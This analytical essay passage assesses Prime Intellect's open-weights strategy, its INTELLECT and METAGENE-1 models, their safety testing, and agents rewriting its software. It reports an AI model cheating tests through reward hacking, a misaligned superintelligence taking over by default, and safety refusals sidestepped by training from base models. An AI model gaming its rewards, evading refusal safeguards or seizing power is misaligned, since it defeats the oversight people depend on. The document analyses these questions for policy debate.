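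Critics also worry that more competition means less caution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, from late 2024, Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, made the general argument that every developer has a reason to race and that anyone who drops out on principle leaves the field to people who care less. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, similarly notes that in a market with several AGI companies, if one declines to build a harmful product, another may build it. Open frontier weights would add competitors who could start from a finished model, so a lab that paused would lose its lead sooner. But being first would be worth less if everyone soon had the same model, which might weaken the urge to race. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

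The last argument is about misalignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the founder of the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligent AI to take over by default. He explained in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that it would do so because it could pursue its goals better without people, not because it would hate them. If he is right, each of a thousand misaligned AIs would have the same reason to take over as a single one.

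Defenders of open models can reply that if many groups build AIs in different ways, some may turn out well, and people could use those to catch or resist the others. If there were only one superintelligence and it was misaligned, people would have no second chance. But like the founders' case for many superintelligences, this reply depends on real variety among the AIs and some success at alignment.

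Alignment might not be enough. Michael Nielsen, whose essay Clark summarized in *Import AI 409*, thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence gives people and "the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies". That is also a reason to fear the founders' remedy of spreading ownership among millions of people, because one careless or malicious owner could cause a catastrophe.

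### Other remedies for concentrated power

Opponents of open weights don't necessarily trust closed labs. Leahy thinks that no private corporation should be building AGI in the foreseeable future, and that the choice belongs to humanity and its democracies. He also accuses much of the AI safety movement, including Anthropic and people around the funder Open Philanthropy, of warning about AGI while wanting to build it. Weisser made a similar charge about safety advocates and the big labs but named nobody. However, Leahy wants governments to stop the race, while Weisser wants more people to be able to join it.

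Kokotajlo describes the concentration of power much as Prime Intellect's founders do. He expects one to five companies to end up with giant networks of data centers, each company running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. As a result, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Nobody can currently choose those minds' values, because alignment is unsolved. If someone solves it, he expects a chief executive or a group of at most a hundred people to make the choice, which he also finds terrifying.

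Kokotajlo has considered a scenario close to the founders' alternative, in which AI progress happens gradually across millions or billions of small GPU clusters. He thinks it might be possible with early coordination and regulation, but won't happen by default because the returns to scale are so large. His deepest disagreement with Weisser may be that he thinks governments would have to force power to spread, whereas Weisser expects this to happen if they don't interfere.

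Kokotajlo would rather accept that there will be only a few superintelligent AIs and let everyone vote on their values. People would receive guaranteed rights and a share of the profits. Countries would verify their agreements by tracking the great majority of chips, so any secret data center would be small by comparison. The plan assumes that developers can give an AI the values people vote for, and that whoever runs the process respects the result. Weisser's objection to a world government would partly apply to this plan too. Kokotajlo puts the odds of a good future at about 25–30%.

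Bostrom, whose forecasts Weisser admires, would spread ownership through the stock market. In his open global investment model, one or more AGI companies sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, and the host government sets safety rules and promises not to seize the company. His example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could also buy the second, and founders and other key parties might hold the third.

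This resembles Prime Intellect's original plan to give contributors a stake, but it relies on existing company law and property rights. Bostrom mainly compares his proposal with a nationalized American project, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. If only Americans, about 4.2% of the world's population, shared the national project, and did so equally, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

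Bostrom's model would be somewhat less unequal than nationalization but still extremely unequal. He concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, though governments and charities could buy shares for them. The example also shows that a company can spread its profits widely while a few people keep most of the votes. The model needs fewer new institutions than Kokotajlo's plan, an advantage that matters if AGI is close.

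Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, agrees more with Prime Intellect's founders than with their critics, but he takes the dangers of open access more seriously than the founders do. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objected to letting a handful of companies decide who may work on frontier AI. His example was an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which the company could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models.

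He rejected "openness at all costs" as well. He wants a research commons, funded with public and philanthropic money, that would give scientists from many institutions state-of-the-art models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits that it couldn't match the budgets of the biggest labs, but hopes its researchers would find safety methods and designs that those labs overlook. Labenz had asked for something similar on a smaller scale, saying the labs should give safety and academic researchers much deeper access to their models.

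A commons could let outsiders scrutinize models, as Weisser wants, without giving everyone a copy of the weights. Konwinski doesn't say whether the commons would publish its most capable models, or who would decide to hold one back. Labenz's objection about irreversible releases would also apply to a commons that published everything. If it withheld some models, its managers would have some of the power over access that Konwinski criticizes in the labs, though they might have to answer to the public for how they used it.

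## The evidence on the disputed points

Parts of this dispute depend on what Prime Intellect has built. The founders' remedy for concentrated power works only if independent groups can train models that matter, and their safety argument holds only if open weights help defenders more than attackers. The company's technical reports contain a lot of evidence about training and much less about safety.

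### How separate sites train one model

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, had internet links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between their sites. Links inside a modern data center can reach 3,200. DiLoCo gets around this by having the sites exchange changes only once per round of training. If k sites start a round with the same weights, θ, and site i finishes with weights θᵢ, their average change is:

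Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

A second training rule uses Δ to update the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and the next round begins.

INTELLECT-1's sites merged their changes every 100 steps, which cut traffic 100-fold. They also rounded each number they sent from 32 bits to 8, bringing the total reduction to 400-fold. The 2,000-fold reduction that defi-kai reported would require 500 steps between merges, but the team chose 100 to be cautious.

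After each 38-minute round, merging took a median of 103 seconds when all the sites were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents, so the machines still spent 96% and 83% of their time computing, respectively. Slow links are evidently not much of an obstacle for a model of this size.

Model size may be a bigger obstacle. Each participating server had eight H100s, Nvidia's main data-center GPU at the time, and held a complete copy of the model. A much larger model wouldn't fit on one server, so with this method each participant would need a cluster of servers, which would rule out most of the people the founders want to involve.

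### From three continents to one cluster

| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Size (number of weights) | 10 billion | 32 billion | 106 billion, with 12 billion active at a time |
| Starting point | From scratch | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | GLM-4.5-Air base, from Z.ai |
| Hardware | Up to 112 H100s | Contributors' assorted GPUs and a central cluster | 512 H200s |
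| Location | Up to eight data centers on three continents | Contributors' sites around the world, with central updates | One cluster, location undisclosed |
| Training time | 42 days | Two weeks | Two months |

INTELLECT-1 is the only one of the three that Prime Intellect trained from scratch. Thirty contributors supplied the servers, and the run grew from 4 servers to 14 as they joined. Training worked well as servers came and went, although the team had to return to a saved copy once, when 4 of 12 servers dropped out together.

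The finished INTELLECT-1 base model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, where guessing would get 25%. Meta's first Llama models, trained on about the same amount of text, had scored 35.1% with 7 billion weights and 46.9% with 13 billion. Distributed training doesn't seem to have ruined the model, but INTELLECT-1 had newer training data than Llama, so roughly matching Llama is less impressive than it looks. Further training raised the score to 49.9%, partly by using outputs from Meta's much larger Llama 3.1, so even this model depended to some extent on a big lab.

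Contributors did about four-fifths of the computing for INTELLECT-2, but Prime Intellect still updated the weights and assigned the work centrally. The company reported that the model scored 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school math contest, compared with 76.6% for QwQ, its starting model. On the 2025 contest, the scores were 64.9% and 64.8%. The company said the gains were small because Alibaba had already trained QwQ heavily with reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that strangers' machines can take part in this kind of training, but weak evidence that they can produce a much better model.

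INTELLECT-3 improved much more on its starting point. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, compared it with the assistant that Z.ai, a Chinese lab, made from the same base model. INTELLECT-3 scored higher on all six benchmarks, including 88.0% to 82.0% on the 2025 AIME and 69.3% to 61.5% on a coding test. It scored below DeepSeek's larger V3.2 on a test of graduate-level science, by 74.4% to 81.4%.

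But INTELLECT-3 is not evidence for training across distant sites. Its 64 servers exchanged data over InfiniBand, a fast network designed for use inside data centers. The servers were therefore almost certainly at a single site, though Senghaas and colleagues don't name the location.

INTELLECT-3 appears to be the latest INTELLECT model, as Prime Intellect's blog listing through June 2026 includes no later one. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to run thousands of coding agents. This was a sensible engineering choice, but it also shows how much the company relies on larger labs to keep publishing weights.

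### The distance to the frontier

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. For INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × 10^22 operations, or less than 1% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training, reports that the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or about 600 times as many as INTELLECT-1. At INTELLECT-1's pace, the training would have taken about 70 years.

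Frontier training has grown since Llama 3 came out in 2024. If a modern frontier run uses 100,000 chips, which is within the range Clark gave in March 2026, it uses about 900 times as many as INTELLECT-1 did at its peak and 200 times as many as INTELLECT-3's cluster had. Chip counts are a crude comparison because newer chips are faster and some runs last longer, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that large.

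Jaghouar and colleagues expected incentives to close the gap. They pointed out that Bitcoin's network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and argued that pooled AI training could eventually exceed any central facility if contributors had a similar reason to join. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract enormous amounts of hardware, but its miners work on separate guesses and barely need to communicate, and the network pays them automatically. Prime Intellect's own system for rewarding contributors seems to have stopped at a test version.

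Prime Intellect has yet to show that a community can train a frontier model on distributed machines, though this evidence doesn't prove that distributed training can't reach the frontier. The company might have been able to train INTELLECT-3 across several sites and chosen one cluster because it was cheaper or easier. But that would be discouraging for a company founded to make scattered machines competitive.

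The company's July 2026 pitch, which its investor Intel Capital also published, relies on reinforcement learning instead. INTELLECT-3 supports part of that pitch, because a fairly small company took a public base model and improved on the work of the lab that made it.

It could do so only because Z.ai had paid for the initial training and given away the resulting model. Reinforcement learning spreads the ability to adapt frontier models more than the ability to create them. If the labs that publish strong base models stopped, Prime Intellect's customers could keep improving the models they had, but they would probably fall further behind with each new closed model.

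### METAGENE-1 and the case for release

Prime Intellect's most careful argument for releasing a model concerns METAGENE-1. The company built it with the University of Southern California and the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for signs of new pandemics in sewage. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) used wastewater collected over six months, mainly from cities in California and Missouri. The samples yielded more than 1.5 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, mostly in fragments of 100 to 300 letters. Standard software couldn't identify 41% of the fragments.

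The model has 7 billion weights and learned to predict the next piece of each fragment, much as a language model predicts the next word. Once it has learned what ordinary sewage contains, a sequence it predicts badly may be worth investigating.

Liu and colleagues first tested whether the model could distinguish human viruses from other material after a little extra training. It averaged 93, compared with 88 for the best of the four rival models, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But the team had identified the viruses by matching them to a database of known ones, so this test doesn't show that the model would recognize a new virus.

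In a second test, which came closer to that, the model had to separate sewage sequences from mouse DNA, human DNA and random letters. It scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A new virus might look much more like ordinary sewage than mouse DNA does, and so might be harder to pick out. METAGENE-1 is a promising tool for defenders, but these results don't show that it would catch an outbreak earlier than existing methods.

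The team gave several reasons for thinking the release was safe. Similar genetic models were already public, including some of the same size. METAGENE-1 accepts only genetic sequences, so nobody can give it complicated instructions, and it has little ability to reason. The team also designed it to detect pathogens rather than create them, training it mostly on short fragments and limiting it to 512 tokens at a time.

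The model can process at most 512 tokens at once. Tokens average about 4.6 genetic letters, so that is roughly 2,300 letters, while a coronavirus genome has about 30,000. Someone could try to assemble a genome from many pieces, but the model would never process enough of it at once to make the pieces work together.

This is a better safeguard than a refusal because the model lacks the ability altogether. It isn't permanent, since anyone with the weights can keep training the model. Liu and colleagues did this themselves, adding human and other animal genomes in a second stage to make the model useful for more tasks. An attacker might try to extend the model to longer sequences, but would probably do better to start from Evo, an open model already built for longer sequences.

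The team's safety section contains arguments but no experiments, and nobody reports having tried to make METAGENE-1 produce something dangerous. The arguments are fairly convincing for a model this limited, and the team acknowledged that larger versions could help people design new pathogens. It committed to "thoroughly evaluating the safety and potential for misuse" of more capable pathogen-detection models before releasing them openly. It didn't specify the tests, who would run them or what result would prevent a release. Prime Intellect's blog listing shows no successor through June 2026, so the team has probably not had to act on this commitment yet.

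### Attackers, defenders and safeguards

METAGENE-1 can't settle whether open weights favor defenders in general, because general-purpose models lack the features that make it safe. The 2026 evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. An open model helped defenders in the Hugging Face break-in, but that case involves only one company. The prototype virus that Clark described shows what attackers could do with open weights but not how often they do it. Determining which side gains more would require comparing the harm that open models add with the harm they prevent, counting only what people couldn't have done with other tools, and these examples don't allow that comparison.

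They also leave out how well the safeguards on open models last. Prime Intellect's own models offer some indirect evidence. Z.ai published GLM-4.5-Air both as a base model and as a finished assistant, and developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests while turning it from a base model into an assistant. Prime Intellect started from the base model, so INTELLECT-3 didn't inherit whatever Z.ai had taught its assistant to refuse. Anyone starting from the base model could skip that stage without having to break a safeguard.

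INTELLECT-3 may still refuse some requests. Its training data includes general conversations generated by DeepSeek's R1, and it could have learned refusals from them. But Senghaas and colleagues list sources covering math, code, science, tool use, general chat and following instructions, and identify none of them as safety training.

Further training can also weaken earlier training by accident. INTELLECT-2 scored 81.5% on a test of following instructions, down from QwQ's 83.4%. Prime Intellect thought this was probably because it had trained the model only on math and code. The drop is small, and the test didn't measure whether the model refuses dangerous instructions. Still, a business that trains an open model on its own narrow tasks would be wise to recheck the model's safeguards afterwards.

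### What the company tests before release

On The Cognitive Revolution, Weisser supported red teaming and testing before wide release. The main texts of the three INTELLECT reports describe no red teaming, no tests of whether the models would help with weapons or cyberattacks, and no conditions under which the company would withhold a model. The closest thing to a safety test is INTELLECT-1's score on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The announcement of the largest model, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025), has a section on moving toward "open superintelligence" but no safety results or release criteria.

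The company may have run tests that it didn't publish, but that would be odd given how much else it publishes. It released INTELLECT-1's training data and intermediate versions, and the tasks and scoring code for INTELLECT-3. These releases fit Weisser's view that openness lets outsiders find problems. But outsiders can only start looking once the weights are out, and nobody is obliged to look.

The contrast with METAGENE-1 is striking, especially since Jaghouar and Hagemann worked on both it and INTELLECT-3. One reason the METAGENE-1 team gave for releasing a genetic model was that it couldn't reason or follow complicated instructions as language models can. By that logic, INTELLECT-3 needed at least as careful a discussion. Its training included 29,300 science problems, some in chemistry and biology, and tasks in which it ran commands and edited software.

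Prime Intellect could probably have justified releasing INTELLECT-3. The base model was already public and stronger open models existed, so the release may have added very little risk. The company made a similar argument for METAGENE-1 in about a page. Its promise to test future models covered only pathogen detection, so releasing INTELLECT-3 didn't break it, but the company doesn't seem to have applied the same care to its language models.

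Prime Intellect released *INTELLECT-3* under the MIT license, according to the model card. The license lets people use, change and sell the model for any purpose, so it doesn't limit misuse. A stricter license wouldn't stop a criminal, though it might influence legitimate businesses. Terms of service could bind people who use the company's hosted services, but not someone running a downloaded copy.

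Prime Intellect takes security seriously within its own systems. Senghaas and colleagues describe running code written by the model in isolated sandboxes, with controls on each sandbox's network access. For INTELLECT-2, the company gave no partial credit to programs that passed only some of their tests, to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns points without doing the task. It published research on the same problem in May 2026. The work on reward hacking is relevant to misalignment, because a model that learns to cheat on its tests may learn to cheat elsewhere, but it doesn't show what a stranger could do with the finished weights.

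### Self-improving agents

Prime Intellect has promoted Lab as a platform for "self-improving agents" since May 2026. The company's most detailed example of agents working on their own software is the October rewrite of Prime Agent, its program for running AI agents. Over two weeks, Prime Agent directed more than 2,000 agents that translated its code into another programming language. The agents rewrote the program around the model, GLM-5.3, but did not change the model's weights, so this is a much weaker form of self-improvement than an AI training its own successor.

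Thomas and colleagues wanted the agents to work with as little human intervention as possible. One agent planned each piece of work and another wrote the code. A third, using a different model, looked for reasons the code was wrong, and a fourth ran tests in a fresh sandbox. Code that failed either check went back to the agent that wrote it. The team also compared the old and new programs' behavior directly. Thomas and colleagues say that these checks "let us cut back on human review" and that people found most of the remaining bugs later by using the program.

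The checks suited the job because the old program showed how the new one should behave. If the new program displayed a different screen or sent a different request, the agents could see that something was wrong. They would be less likely to catch a weakness that didn't change normal behavior. More ambitious projects, such as having agents design a better training method, would have no old version to compare against.

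Weisser had said he wanted people to stay involved in autonomous research and to develop such systems in small steps. The rewrite partly fits that, since people set the priorities and the task had clear limits. But the company presents reduced human review as an achievement, and it plans to make the same process reusable for other work. Its users will then have to decide how much human review to keep, including for tasks where automatic tests can't establish whether the agents' work is correct.
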